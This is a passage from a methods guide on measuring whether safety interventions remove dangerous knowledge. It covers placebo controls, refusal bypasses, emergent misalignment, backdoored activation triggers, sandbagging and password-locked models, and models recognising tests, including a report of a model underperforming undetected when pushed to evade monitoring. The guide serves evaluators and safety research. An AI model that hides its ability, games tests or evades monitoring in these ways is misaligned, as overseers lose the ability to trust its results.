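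A stronger placebo can help decide between subtraction and calibration. The developer could train the placebo model for longer, until its control score has also fallen by 6 points. Subtraction and calibration then always give the same answer, because the two control falls are equal. If the placebo model's sensitive score has fallen by 9 points, the selective effect is −11, and if it has fallen by 7, the effect is −13.

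Calibration is also unreliable when the placebo's losses are this small. With 400 questions in each set, losses of 3 and 2 points amount to only 12 and 8 questions. If the placebo model had got 4 more control questions right, the ratio would be 3 instead of 1.5, and the estimated effect would shrink from −11 to −2. The same 4 questions would change the subtracted estimate only from −13 to −12. Several placebo runs would help, since training runs also vary by chance.

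### Testing the ratio on weaker versions of the model

A developer can also estimate the ratio from versions of the model that are weaker for reasons unrelated to safety, such as an earlier training checkpoint, a smaller model from the same family, or a compressed version that stores each parameter less precisely. If general capability affects both task sets equally, each of these should lose about as many points on the sensitive questions as on the controls.

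| Invented example | Sensitive score | Control score | Ratio of falls | Implied selective effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 70% | 72% | | |
| Earlier checkpoint | 61% | 66% | 1.50 | −11 points |
| Smaller sibling | 50% | 60% | 1.67 | −10 points |
| Compressed version | 66% | 69% | 1.33 | −12 points |

Each value in the last column is the intervention's 20-point fall on the sensitive questions minus the ratio times its 6-point fall on the control questions. All three versions suggest that damage affects the sensitive questions more than the control questions, so the uncorrected D of −14 is probably too large in magnitude.

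Each version is weaker for a different reason, and none is damaged in quite the same way as an unlearned model. An early checkpoint may not have seen much text on one of the subjects. Small models tend to know fewer rare facts, so the smaller sibling could give too high a ratio if the sensitive questions depend on them. Compression adds small errors throughout the model, which is perhaps closest to indiscriminate damage, but mild compression may barely lower either score. If the ratios had ranged from 0.5 to 3, no single correction would be justified, and the developer should report the whole range of implied effects.

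As with the reference models used to match difficulty, all the versions should be equally willing to answer the sensitive questions.

### Leaving out one component

Safety training often mixes harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with ordinary answers. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested what the harmless examples do. They trained an uncensored version of Llama 3, then gave it harmless requests made by removing the harmful part of the training prompts. The original model refused about 4% of these requests. After training on refusals alone, the model refused 100%, and it still refused 71% when most of the training weight was on harmless examples.

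They then replaced the general instructions from Alpaca with harmless requests derived from the harmful ones. Refusals of GSM8K's school mathematics problems fell from 95.75% to 0.99%. The success rate of harmful requests on SORRY-Bench rose from 1.4% to 8.0%, still far below the 85.7% before training. The source of the harmless examples seems to matter a great deal, but this is not a clean ablation because the Alpaca set had about 22,000 examples and the new one had 248. Training on 248 Alpaca examples would show how much of the difference came from size.

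Components can also depend on each other, so removing them one at a time can give misleading results. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied why training on harmless data can make a model comply with harmful requests. They inserted alarming keywords into harmless instructions, which made the model likely to refuse, and then trained it to answer them normally. The next table shows how often the trained model responded to harmful requests without a refusal phrase.

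| Position of keywords | One keyword | Four keywords |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Together at the end | 9% | 5% |
| Scattered through the instruction | 11% | 69% |

With four scattered keywords, the rate is 69%. Moving the keywords to the end lowers it by 64 points, and removing three of them instead lowers it by 58. These drops add up to more than the whole rate because neither scattering the keywords nor using four of them has much effect without the other. Wang and colleagues think that a model can learn to ignore keywords in a fixed position, while scattered ones make it less willing to refuse in general. They trained only one model for each combination, but a gap of around 60 points is unlikely to be luck.

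Researchers can also split a steering direction into its components. The discussion of *steering towards automated grading degrades alignment*, a LessWrong post, includes an experiment with a direction that combined two contrasts: whether a machine or a person does the grading, and whether the grader rewards correctness or quality. The experimenter tested each component separately, along with a random direction of equal strength. The table shows how often the model misbehaved in two simulated scenarios when steered backwards and then forwards along each direction.

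| Direction | Murder | Leaking information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 54% → 88% | 72% → 88% |
| Who grades | 72% → 72% | 72% → 72% |
| What the grader rewards | 56% → 78% | 50% → 92% |
| Random | 66% → 72% | 78% → 62% |

The ablation suggests that what the grader rewards matters more than who does the grading. In the first row, the original direction changed the murder rate by 34 points, while the random direction changed it by only 6. But both changed the leaking rate by 16 points, one raising it and the other lowering it, so the original direction's effect on leaking is no larger than what a random direction can produce.

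### Insecure code and its two placebos

Placebos were important in *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025), which fine-tuned models to write code with security vulnerabilities. The models then also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for example by giving malicious advice. One possible explanation was that any further training on code weakens a model's earlier safety training.

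Betley and colleagues therefore trained other models on secure code, and these did not become broadly misaligned. They trained a third group on insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate purpose. Giordani (2025) explains in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that the answers in this educational set were identical to those in the original insecure set. Only the requests differed, for example by saying that the user wanted to test a security scanner. These models didn't become broadly misaligned either, so vulnerable code was not enough by itself. Broad misalignment seemed to require vulnerable code that the user had not asked for.

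Giordani compared the two sets by calculating how each training example would change a model's parameters. Examples from the two sets often pushed the parameters in unrelated or opposite directions, even though the answers were the same. But Giordani subtracted average values before comparing the examples, which can itself make two groups look opposed, so this is stronger evidence that the sets teach different things than that they teach opposite things.

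*Follow the Gradient* (2026) still describes both placebos as free of the effect, but the educational one was less inert than it first appeared. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained on the educational set write insecure code about as often as models trained on the original set. When a short instruction tells them that the user is teaching a cybersecurity class, models trained on the educational set also show some broad misalignment, while the model without this training shows none.

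The educational set thus seems to contain some of what causes the bad behaviour. The framing apparently taught the model to confine most of that behaviour to a particular context, which the usual test prompts didn't include. Subtracting this placebo's result on prompts about teaching would therefore remove some of the effect the researchers wanted to measure. Evaluators can guard against this by testing the placebo model on prompts that resemble its training data as well as on the standard test.

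### Harmless data that weakens refusals

Wang and colleagues went beyond keywords and rewrote whole instructions to make a model more likely to refuse them, but kept the original harmless answers as training targets. In one test on a small Llama model, they compared these rewrites with the original instructions and with ordinary paraphrases. A language model rated the answers to harmful requests from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help).

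| Training instructions | Harmful requests answered without a refusal phrase | Average harm rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 4% | 1.04 |
| Ordinary paraphrases | 16% | 1.27 |
| Rewritten to provoke refusals | 94% | 2.47 |

The paraphrases are a placebo that measures the effect of rewriting alone. The special rewrites exceed the original instructions by 90 points, and the paraphrases account for 12 of those, so most of the effect depends on something that ordinary paraphrases lack.

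To test whether that ingredient is the tendency to provoke refusals, the researchers built four more datasets from the same 100 examples. They varied how strongly the instructions were rewritten but kept the answers, dataset size and amount of training the same. Before training, a larger Llama model refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the instructions in the four sets. After training, its average harm ratings were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, compared with 1.00 after training on the original instructions. General damage from fine-tuning can't easily explain this steady increase. However, the strongest rewrites may also have the strangest wording, and the researchers trained only one model per dataset.

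The last placebo kept the 1,000 rewritten instructions and replaced the ordinary answers with refusals. Wang and colleagues expected the model to stay safe, since it would no longer be learning to answer requests that it had wanted to refuse. On the safety test alone, the prediction came true. The harmless requests told a different story:

| Training answers | Distinct answers in training | Harmful requests answered without a refusal phrase | Harmless requests refused |
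| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fine-tuning | | 1% | 3.0% |
| Original answers | 1,000 | 94% | 3.5% |
| One fixed refusal | 1 | 0% | 100% |
| Mixed refusals | 154 | 0% | 66.5% |

The model trained on one fixed refusal answered every test prompt with that exact sentence. The model trained on mixed refusals still refused two thirds of the harmless requests. The placebo had removed the supposed active ingredient but added a strong effect of its own. Wang and colleagues call this control "attempted and unresolved", because a model that refuses almost indiscriminately would pass the safety test whether or not their theory was correct. They suggest writing varied refusals for every instruction or mixing in ordinary harmless examples.

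The harmless requests are less useful for judging the model trained on the original answers. Its refusals of harmful requests fell by 93 points, while its refusals of harmless ones rose by half a point. Wang and colleagues conclude that the change is specific to safety. But the original model refused only 3% of the harmless requests, so that rate could not have fallen by more than 3 points. The result rules out the possibility that the model started refusing everything, but it can't show whether the model became less willing to refuse in general. Borderline harmless requests, which the original model often refuses, would be a better control.

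### Pushing a model in random directions

Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, used random directions to test whether a hidden weakness was specific or general. They trained three small models to refuse harmful requests in normal use but comply when a particular small push was applied to their activations at one middle layer. Then, without using the trained direction, they searched for a push of the same size that would make the model agree to each request. The placebo was a push in a random direction, within the same size limit.

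| Model | Original model: targeted push | Original model: random push | Altered model: targeted push | Altered model: random push |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3% | 1% | 54% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9% | 5% | 86% | 1% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 48% | 12% | 82% | 7% |

The figures show how often each model complied with 100 harmful requests. Random pushes did not make the altered models comply more readily than the originals. They should have if the altered models had become fragile in general, so the weakness depends on the direction of the push. The result is least clear for Qwen, because even the original model often complies after a targeted push.

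The placebo matters more for models that are already close to complying. Jiang and colleagues also tested Dolphin, a publicly available model without the usual safety alignment. It complied with 73% of harmful requests without a push and 92% with a targeted one, an apparent gain of 19 points. A push in a random direction raised the rate to 87%, so 14 of those points did not depend on the targeted direction.

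Random pushes can stop being harmless when they are strong. In the altered Qwen model, compliance never rose above 12% when the random push was up to 12% of the usual activation size, but it reached 92% at one layer when the push was 24%. The altered Gemma and Llama models still complied with nothing at that strength. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that one of three random directions partly broke the model's refusals when the push was larger than the activations themselves, so its main experiments used smaller pushes. The strength at which random pushes start to matter evidently differs between models, so evaluators need to test the placebo at every strength they use.

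The effect of random directions can also depend on the behaviour. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), they had no clear effect on how often a model declined to answer, though the researchers ran that control only once. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), steering in random directions made some larger Qwen models drift towards English. The direction the researchers had identified still worked better, and they recommend judging it against how sensitive each model is to steering in any direction.

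### Unrelated directions in safety tests

Developers now use steering in the tests reported in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. A model might behave well because it recognises a test, so for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of this recognition and looked for changes in behaviour. Suppression led to "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", according to the system card as quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*. To attribute those increases to lost awareness of the test, an evaluator needs to know how steering of the same strength in an unrelated direction would change behaviour.

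Smith's AI-generated news summary, *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, reports that a team at the UK's AI Security Institute tried this on GLM-5, an open-weight model. One placebo was the difference between the model's activations on two sentences, one about putting a book on the top shelf and the other about putting it on the bottom shelf. Pushing the model towards the bottom shelf usually led it to commit blackmail in a simulated scenario. When pushed towards the top shelf, it didn't commit blackmail and said more often that it was being tested. The effect was about as large as that of a direction meant to suppress awareness of being tested. The team still thinks Anthropic's method probably detects real changes in behaviour during tests, but wants more evidence before anyone relies on it.

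If this result holds for other models, directions taken from unrelated sentences are a stricter placebo than random directions. A random direction is nearly perpendicular to most of the directions a model uses, while the difference between two sentences probably overlaps with several of them. Evaluators could take directions from many unrelated pairs and check whether the targeted direction stands out from the rest.

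Features for a related behaviour can be a stricter control than a random direction. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) compared steering with scheming-related features to steering with features related to sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Both made an open OpenAI model more aware of being evaluated, by about the same amount. The comparison with sycophancy therefore showed that the effect was not specific to scheming, whereas a random direction could have shown only that the scheming features had some effect.

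### When a placebo is too weak

Fine-tuning on harmless data can be a much weaker intervention than the real procedure, even with the same number of examples and steps. If the model already predicts the harmless text well, each step barely changes its parameters. The placebo then leaves both scores almost unchanged, so its D is about zero and subtracting it makes almost no difference. Removing random documents has a similar weakness, because most facts appear in many documents and will remain in the data, whereas a filter can remove nearly every document on a subject. Removing an equally large harmless subject, such as the chemistry of dyes, would test whether losing a whole subject has wider effects.

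A developer can check a placebo's strength by measuring how far it moved the parameters, how much it changed the model's predictions on neutral text and how much it lowered the control score. The developer can also compare the direction of the parameter changes, as Wang and colleagues did for training on their rewritten instructions and on the originals. In one group of parameters, the two sets of changes had a cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. The placebo therefore seems to have reproduced a substantial part of what the real training did.

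Among the 5% of parameters in that group where the two changes differed most, the similarity fell to −0.06. This second figure is weak evidence about the quality of the placebo, because choosing the parameters with the largest differences makes a low similarity likely. Cosine similarity also doesn't measure the size of a change, so a placebo could move the parameters in the right direction but by far too little.

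## Separating refusal and deliberate underperformance from lost ability

Even when matched controls and a strong placebo show that an intervention selectively lowered the sensitive score, the model may still have the ability but be unwilling to use it. To distinguish this from lost ability, evaluators have to record more than whether each answer was right.

### Counting refusals separately

Evaluators should label every response as correct, wrong, refused or incoherent. A wrong answer is a real attempt that fails. An incoherent response, such as a repeated word or a garbled command, is not a usable attempt. A large number of incoherent responses suggests that the intervention damaged the model.

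Suppose that the model in the invented example writes out its answers, so that it can refuse, and that the counts are as follows.

| Invented example | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Incoherent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitive questions, before | 280 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensitive questions, after | 200 | 120 | 80 | 0 |
| Control questions, before | 288 | 112 | 0 | 0 |
| Control questions, after | 264 | 136 | 0 | 0 |

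After the intervention, the model refuses 80 of the 400 sensitive questions and gets 200 of the other 320 right. The original model got 220 of those same 320 right. Accuracy on the questions that both versions answered therefore fell from 68.75% to 62.5%, or 6.25 points, about the same as the 6-point fall on the controls. On these questions

D = −6.25 − (−6) = −0.25 points,

so refusal accounts for nearly all of the original D of −14. The developer can fairly claim that the model is less willing to answer dangerous questions, but these counts give almost no support to a claim that it knows less about them.

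Refusals of control questions need the same treatment. Suppose the modified model had refused 16 controls, 12 of which the original model got right. On the other 384, accuracy would have fallen about 3 points, from 71.9% to 68.75%. D on answered questions would be about −3, because half of the apparent loss of general ability was due to refusal.

*SafeArena* (2025), a test of AI agents on website tasks, shows how refusal counts can explain a safety score. It reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed fewer harmful tasks than other models and refused more than 57% of the harmful requests put to it directly, while Qwen2-VL-72B rarely refused.

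A model's willingness to answer also affects its scores on harmless tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its language model Claude Opus 5 describes a test of factual knowledge that grades each response as correct, incorrect or abstained. Opus 5 gave more correct answers than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but also more incorrect ones, so it must have abstained less. An evaluator who saw only the accuracy could mistake some of this willingness to answer for greater knowledge.

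When testing agents, the evaluator also needs to check what the model did as well as what it said. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 models unethical workplace requests and ordinary office tools. Among the cases where a model made a substantive tool call, 8.57% combined a harmful action with a refusal or an ethical objection. Someone who read only the text could have counted many of these cases as refusals. The exact share is uncertain because the automated judge sometimes confused them with plain compliance.

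### What the answered questions leave out

Looking only at answered questions introduces selection bias, because the modified model's refusals determine which questions are counted. The simplest mistake is to compare its 62.5% on the 320 questions it answered with the original model's 70% on all 400. This gives a fall of 7.5 points, instead of 6.25 when both models are scored on the same 320 questions, because the original model did better than average on the 80 questions that the modified one refuses.

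Using the same 320 questions for both versions removes this error, but it can't show how the modified model would have done on the other 80. The model may refuse the most hazardous questions, which are also the ones where the intervention removed the most knowledge. The next table shows how much the result depends on those 80 questions.

| Assumed ability on the 80 refused questions (invented example) | Total correct | Change from 70% | D |
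| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Would get all 80 right | 280 (70%) | 0 points | +6 points |
| Would get 55 right, the same 6.25-point fall as on the others | 255 (63.75%) | −6.25 points | −0.25 points |
| Would get 20 right, by guessing among four options | 220 (55%) | −15 points | −9 points |
| Would get none right | 200 (50%) | −20 points | −14 points |

Counting every refusal as a wrong answer means making the last row's extreme assumption about what the model knows. From these counts alone, the developer can't rule out a selective 9-point loss of knowledge, even though the answered questions show almost no loss.

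### Testing a helpful-only version

The most direct way to separate refusal from lost ability is to test a version of the model that answers everything, such as a helpful-only version, which Anthropic describes as having no safeguards. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, the helpful-only version of Opus 5 was well below the ability needed to run an online influence campaign by itself, while the fully trained model refused the tasks. If Anthropic had tested only the fully trained model, the refusals would have hidden how capable it was.

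If the intervention is data filtering or unlearning, a developer can apply it to a helpful-only model and calculate D as usual. If the intervention teaches the model to refuse, the developer has to remove the refusals afterwards, which can also damage the model. It is therefore best to apply the same removal procedure to the original model too.

Suppose the developer in the invented example does this, and both versions now answer every question. The original model scores 69% on the sensitive questions and 71% on the controls, and the modified model scores 62% and 65%. Removing the refusals seems to have lowered each model's control score by about a point, but these drops largely cancel in the comparison. D is −7 − (−6) = −1 point, and it no longer depends on a guess about the 80 refused questions.

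*Who Pays More for Safety?* compares the safety cost of four open models across languages. The researchers edited each model's parameters to remove refusals, then gave the original and edited versions harmless prompts that sound dangerous, since ordinary prompts rarely trigger safeguards. Another model judged which answer was more helpful. The safety cost in a language is the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred the version without safeguards.

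In three of the four models, safety training reduced the usefulness of answers more in most other languages than in English. Refusals explained most of the loss on the hardest set of prompts. On the other two sets, counting refusals would have missed the loss, because the versions with and without safety training refused at nearly the same rate. The safety-trained version's answers were still less useful, often because they were less practical or covered less.

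The researchers compared the edited and unedited models on ordinary harmless tasks because the edited models would be a poor baseline if editing had damaged some languages more than others. The gap between them in other languages differed from the English gap by an average of only 0.56 points for Llama and 1.93 points for Qwen2.5, the largest difference among the four models, so uneven damage is an unlikely explanation.

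The fourth model, Qwen3, lost less helpfulness on harmless questions to its safeguards in other languages than in English. The researchers attribute this to the safeguards often failing to activate outside English, which also left users less protected from harmful questions. A small loss of helpfulness therefore doesn't by itself show that safety training is well targeted.

To check the result without editing out any refusals, they trained two models from an earlier, smaller Qwen3. Both received the same 60,000 multilingual instructions, then one received 20,000 more ordinary instructions and the other 20,000 English safety examples. The safety cost was 57.9% in English and averaged 41.6% in four other languages. Between the released Qwen3 model and its edited counterpart, it was 57.4% in English and averaged 47.9% in the other four.

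The ordinary instructions control well for the amount of training but not for its language, because they covered all the languages and the safety examples were only in English. If anything, this mismatch should have increased the safety-trained model's performance loss in the other languages, so it can't easily explain why the loss there was smaller.

Outside evaluators often have no access to a helpful-only version of a model. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) instead measured knowledge with WMDP's chemistry questions, which are mild enough that models usually answer them. It then rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests and measured how often each model complied. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70% to 75% of the knowledge questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%.

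The knowledge test alone would have made these two models look equally dangerous. The compliance test alone would have made o1 look as safe as Gemini 1.5 Pro, which got only about 45% of the chemistry questions right. If someone bypassed the safeguards, o1 would probably be more useful to them than Gemini. Even a careful test may miss some ability, so *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) treats such evaluations as a lower bound on risk.

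### Using harmless problems as stand-ins

An evaluator who bypasses a model's refusals can still underestimate its ability, because the bypass may make its answers worse. This effect is hard to measure with dangerous requests, since judging a weapon design takes expertise and the evaluator usually doesn't know how well the model would have done without safeguards. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems in *The Jailbreak Tax* by making models refuse questions with known answers, including school mathematics. They could then compare the answers given after a bypass with those of the original model.

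A large Llama 3.1 model answered 93.9% of a set of mathematics problems correctly. When researchers instructed it not to answer mathematics questions, it refused 99.6% of them. The researchers then tried eight ways of bypassing the refusals. Some left accuracy almost unchanged, so the model had kept its ability. Another cut accuracy by 91%, to roughly 8%. An evaluator who used only that method might have concluded that the model had lost nearly all its mathematical ability.

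They define the jailbreak tax as the fraction of the original accuracy that disappears:

tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the bypass) ÷ original accuracy.

The accuracy after the bypass counts only the questions that the model answered, while the original accuracy counts all of them. This separates answer quality from how often the bypass works, but it reintroduces the selection bias. One method got answers to fewer than 20% of the biology questions, and those may have been easier or harder than the rest. Comparing both versions on the same answered questions would remove at least the bias from using different questions.

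Nikolić and colleagues also used far controls to check whether making a model refuse had damaged it more widely. A smaller Llama model scored 83.6% on MMLU's social science and humanities questions before it was trained to refuse mathematics, and 84.6% afterward. When it was instructed to refuse rather than trained to, it scored 84.1%. Neither result suggests general damage.

To test real safeguards, one study rewrote school mathematics problems to mention subjects such as bombs without changing the calculation. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of these. Unusual wording could itself make a problem harder, so the study also included versions about unicorns and magic potions, which are just as odd but not dangerous. After the safeguards were bypassed, accuracy on the dangerous-sounding versions was up to 26% lower than on the fantasy ones.

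The researchers kept only problems that the model solved in the fantasy version. This removes problems that the rewriting had spoiled, but the model will have solved some of the remaining ones by luck, as happens whenever problems are selected using the tested model's own answers.

A safety evaluator could use the same approach to measure how much a refusal bypass itself lowers accuracy. If the bypass lowers accuracy by 10 points on harmless questions that the model has been taught to refuse, a 10-point fall on dangerous questions is weak evidence of lost knowledge. The harmless questions need to require similar skills to the dangerous ones, since the bypass may affect factual recall and problem solving differently.

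### Checking that the model can do the harmless version

An agent that never completes a harmful task may be refusing or may be unable to use its tools. Benign competence controls test this with harmless tasks that need the same operations. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) pairs each harmful task with a harmless counterpart. In one pair, the harmful task is to find a passport forger and order a fake passport by email, and the harmless task is to find a consulate and report a lost passport by email. The paper reports refusals separately and also measures how well an agent does on the tasks it doesn't refuse. Its refusal check covers all of an agent's messages because some agents refuse only after using several tools.

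Harmless counterparts can't measure ability if the model refuses them too. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) used AgentHarm to compare safeguards for agents and found that all of them substantially increased refusals of harmless tasks. AgentHarm scores a refused task as zero, so the harmless scores fell. Much of that drop came from refusals, and an evaluator who used the harmless score as a control would wrongly subtract that part as lost ability.

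Bonás and colleagues chose 11 harmful requests from their benchmark and wrote a harmless request for each that used the same kind of tool. In one pair, the harmless request is to pay an authorised invoice and the harmful one is to pay a bribe. They tested 30 models on each pair in five languages with two sets of instructions, for 3,300 trials. The models completed 82.8% of the harmless requests.

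The researchers then calculated how often models took the harmful action, counting only the pairs in which the model had completed the harmless request. The table gives the overall result and the results for four of the models.

| Model | Harmless requests completed | Harmful actions in all pairs | Harmful actions where the harmless request succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 30 models | 2,733 of 3,300 | 313 of 3,300 (9.48%) | 271 of 2,733 (9.92%) |
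| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 110 | 0 of 110 | 0 of 110 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61 of 110 | 0 of 110 | 0 of 61 |
| Qwen3 14B | 106 of 110 | 57 of 110 | 55 of 106 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22 of 110 | 22 of 110 | 4 of 22 |

The overall rate hardly changes, so incompetence does not explain most of the good behaviour in this group. Incompetence matters more for individual models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 both took no harmful actions, but Gemini could do every harmless counterpart, while Haiku failed 49 of them. For those 49 pairs, the lack of a harmful action isn't evidence that Haiku was capable of it and chose not to do it.

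Failing a harmless request doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability to do the task. Llama 3.1 8B took 18 harmful actions in pairs where it had failed the harmless request. The scoring may explain some of this, since a harmless payment counted as a success only if the model used the right tool, amount and accounts, while another model judged whether an action was harmful. Refusals and requests for clarification also counted as failures on harmless requests. The test included only 11 pairs, a small part of the full set of 108 scenarios.

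Competence controls are also useful when the right response is to do nothing. Anthropic tested whether models would properly investigate a confusing computer fault before taking a healthy machine out of service. In every problem, the model should not act. Claude Opus 4.7 scored higher than the newer Mythos 5, but Anthropic attributes this to greater hesitancy, not a more thorough investigation. Adding similar problems in which the machine really is broken would distinguish hesitancy from thoroughness, because a merely hesitant model would fail them.

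### Deliberate underperformance

A model can also sandbag, which means deliberately hiding its ability during an evaluation. Suppose the model in the invented example had answered the 80 questions incorrectly instead of refusing them. The correct totals would still be 200 on the sensitive set and 264 on the controls, and D would still be −14, but there would be no refusals to count. Successful removal and sandbagging only on dangerous questions would both produce a low sensitive score and a normal control score, so developers can't distinguish them using control tasks alone.

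A model can sandbag without scheming. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) suggests that shallow unlearning could cause sandbagging by accident. So could training against refusals, if the model learns to give poor answers instead of refusing openly. That would be a particular problem for helpful-only versions made this way, because their low scores would look like inability.

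Experiments can show sandbagging clearly when researchers already know what the model can do. *Propensities Please* (2026) tells models that high scores on dangerous-capability tests will lead to further training that stops them from helping users. It includes only questions the same model answered correctly under ordinary conditions, so a wrong answer is more likely to reflect unwillingness. However, because of regression to the mean, the model may miss some of these questions on a second ordinary run, so that run's error rate would be a better baseline than zero.

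Evaluators of a newly modified model can't rely on an earlier score for comparison, because the intervention may really have removed the ability. Taylor and colleagues tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging without such a score. One team prepared five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three had no hidden ability but could have odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. The auditors didn't know which were which.

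The auditors first read transcripts, tried different prompts and examined the models' activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three honest models. A sandbagger was especially hard to spot if it had learned to imitate the answers of a real, weaker model. Using item response theory to check answer patterns may also fail in this case, since a good imitator should answer like an ordinary weak model.

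Training restored the hidden ability more effectively. After training on a single correct demonstration of a test question, both sandbagging models recovered their full performance on that test. Training on tests where a model was not sandbagging did not help. An evaluator who trained a model on the control tasks would therefore probably learn nothing about its ability on the sensitive ones, even though the controls are safer to use.

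The auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly, because the same training sometimes raised the scores of honest models. A higher score after training could mean that the model had been hiding ability or that it had just learned what the test required. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend such training for removing sandbagging but consider it less reliable for detection.

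Giving the original model the same demonstration can help distinguish recovered ability from a better grasp of the task. Suppose the demonstration raises the modified model's sensitive score from 50% to 64% and the original model's from 70% to 71%, while their control scores each rise by 1 point, to 67% and 73%. D shrinks from −14 to (64 − 71) − (67 − 73) = −1, so most of the apparent loss was recoverable. If the original model had also gained 14 points on the sensitive task, the demonstration would more likely have improved both models' grasp of the task.

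Recovery from a single example is strong evidence that the knowledge was still there, since one example can't teach a whole subject. It doesn't prove that the model was underperforming deliberately, because a model whose unlearning was incomplete might recover in the same way. Failure to recover is weaker evidence that the knowledge was removed. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to restore than models that sandbag for their own reasons. They also tested only a few models.

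A score far below chance is another possible sign of deliberate underperformance. On a multiple-choice test, a model without the knowledge should score about as well as guessing, so a much lower score suggests that the model can identify the right answers and is avoiding them. Clinical psychologists use this principle to detect people who fake memory problems. On a test of 400 four-option questions, guessing gets 100 right on average and gets 85 or fewer right less than 5% of the time.

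This check misses any sandbagging that leaves the score at or above chance, as in the invented example, where the model still gets 200 right. It can also miss more extreme cases. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) reports that small models told to underperform tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. If the right answers are spread evenly across the options, a model that always picks the same letter scores about 25%, the same as random guessing.

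Developers also check transcripts for sandbagging. Anthropic sampled 850 transcripts from dangerous-capability evaluations of Opus 5, including 500 from a helpful-only version. An automated grader rated 18 as at least slightly concerning. In 16 of those, the model found a way to get more points from the scoring system but declined to use it because it considered this cheating. Anthropic saw no sandbagging that would have affected the results.

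Such audits can catch open sandbagging but can miss a model that hides it well. OpenAI reports that when tests pushed its GPT-6 Astra model to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform without being detected. These tests don't show that the model sandbags in ordinary evaluations.

### Models that recognise tests

A model can only sandbag selectively if it can tell which tasks are tests of dangerous ability. Recognising a test can also affect a model's results without the model intending to deceive, for example if it is more careful when a scenario looks artificial.

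Before the release of Opus 5, the UK AI Security Institute examined whether the model could tell when it was being tested, and Anthropic published the institute's findings in the system card. In tests of whether it would sabotage safety research, Opus 5 mentioned that it might be in a test only 9.8% of the time. But when the institute showed it pairs of real usage data and synthetic imitations and asked it to tell them apart, it was right 95% of the time. Opus 4.7 was right 72% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. A model that rarely mentions being tested may therefore still recognise a test when asked, and the institute could not rule out that Opus 5 recognised the sabotage tests without saying so and behaved better as a result.

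All the models the institute tested could also distinguish its sabotage scenarios from real use. The institute thinks this is partly because the scenarios involve higher stakes than most ordinary work, so a model could tell the two apart by the stakes alone. Comparing real data with imitations of the same data is a stricter test because the content is more closely matched.

The same mismatch can distort D. Sensitive tasks often describe dramatic situations, while controls may look like routine work. If a model behaves differently only when a task looks like a safety test, its sensitive score will change but its control score won't. Evaluators can check for this by mixing both sets with transcripts of real use and asking the model which ones are tests. If it labels the sensitive tasks as tests much more often than the controls, some of D may come from the model recognizing that it is being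 tested.

Making the two sets equally recognisable would remove that difference but would not show how the model behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly says that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should consider this result together with the evidence that the model recognises evaluations.

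## Calculating uncertainty and reporting the result

The developer in the invented example would have got a somewhat different D with a different set of 400 questions or another training run. A standard error measures how much an estimate typically varies by chance. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the estimate, and intervals calculated this way contain the true value about 95% of the time.

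### The standard error of D

The calculation starts from the individual questions. Suppose that after the intervention, 100 of the 400 sensitive questions (25%) go from right to wrong and 20 (5%) go from wrong to right, which gives the net loss of 80. Count each question as −1 if the model lost it, +1 if it gained it and 0 otherwise. The average of these values is the change in the score. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, derive their variance from the share lost, b, and the share gained, c:

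variance = b + c − (b − c)²

standard error = √(variance ÷ number of questions).

| Invented example | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Change | Variance | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitive questions | 25% | 5% | −20 points | 0.260 | 2.55 points |
| Control questions | 11% | 5% | −6 points | 0.156 | 1.98 points |
| D | | | −14 points | | 3.2 points |

The two sets contain different questions, so their errors are independent and the standard error of D is √(2.55² + 1.98²) = 3.2 points. The 95% interval runs from about −20 to −8. It accounts only for random variation in the choice of questions and in the model's answers, not for the bias that arises when general damage affects the two sets unequally.

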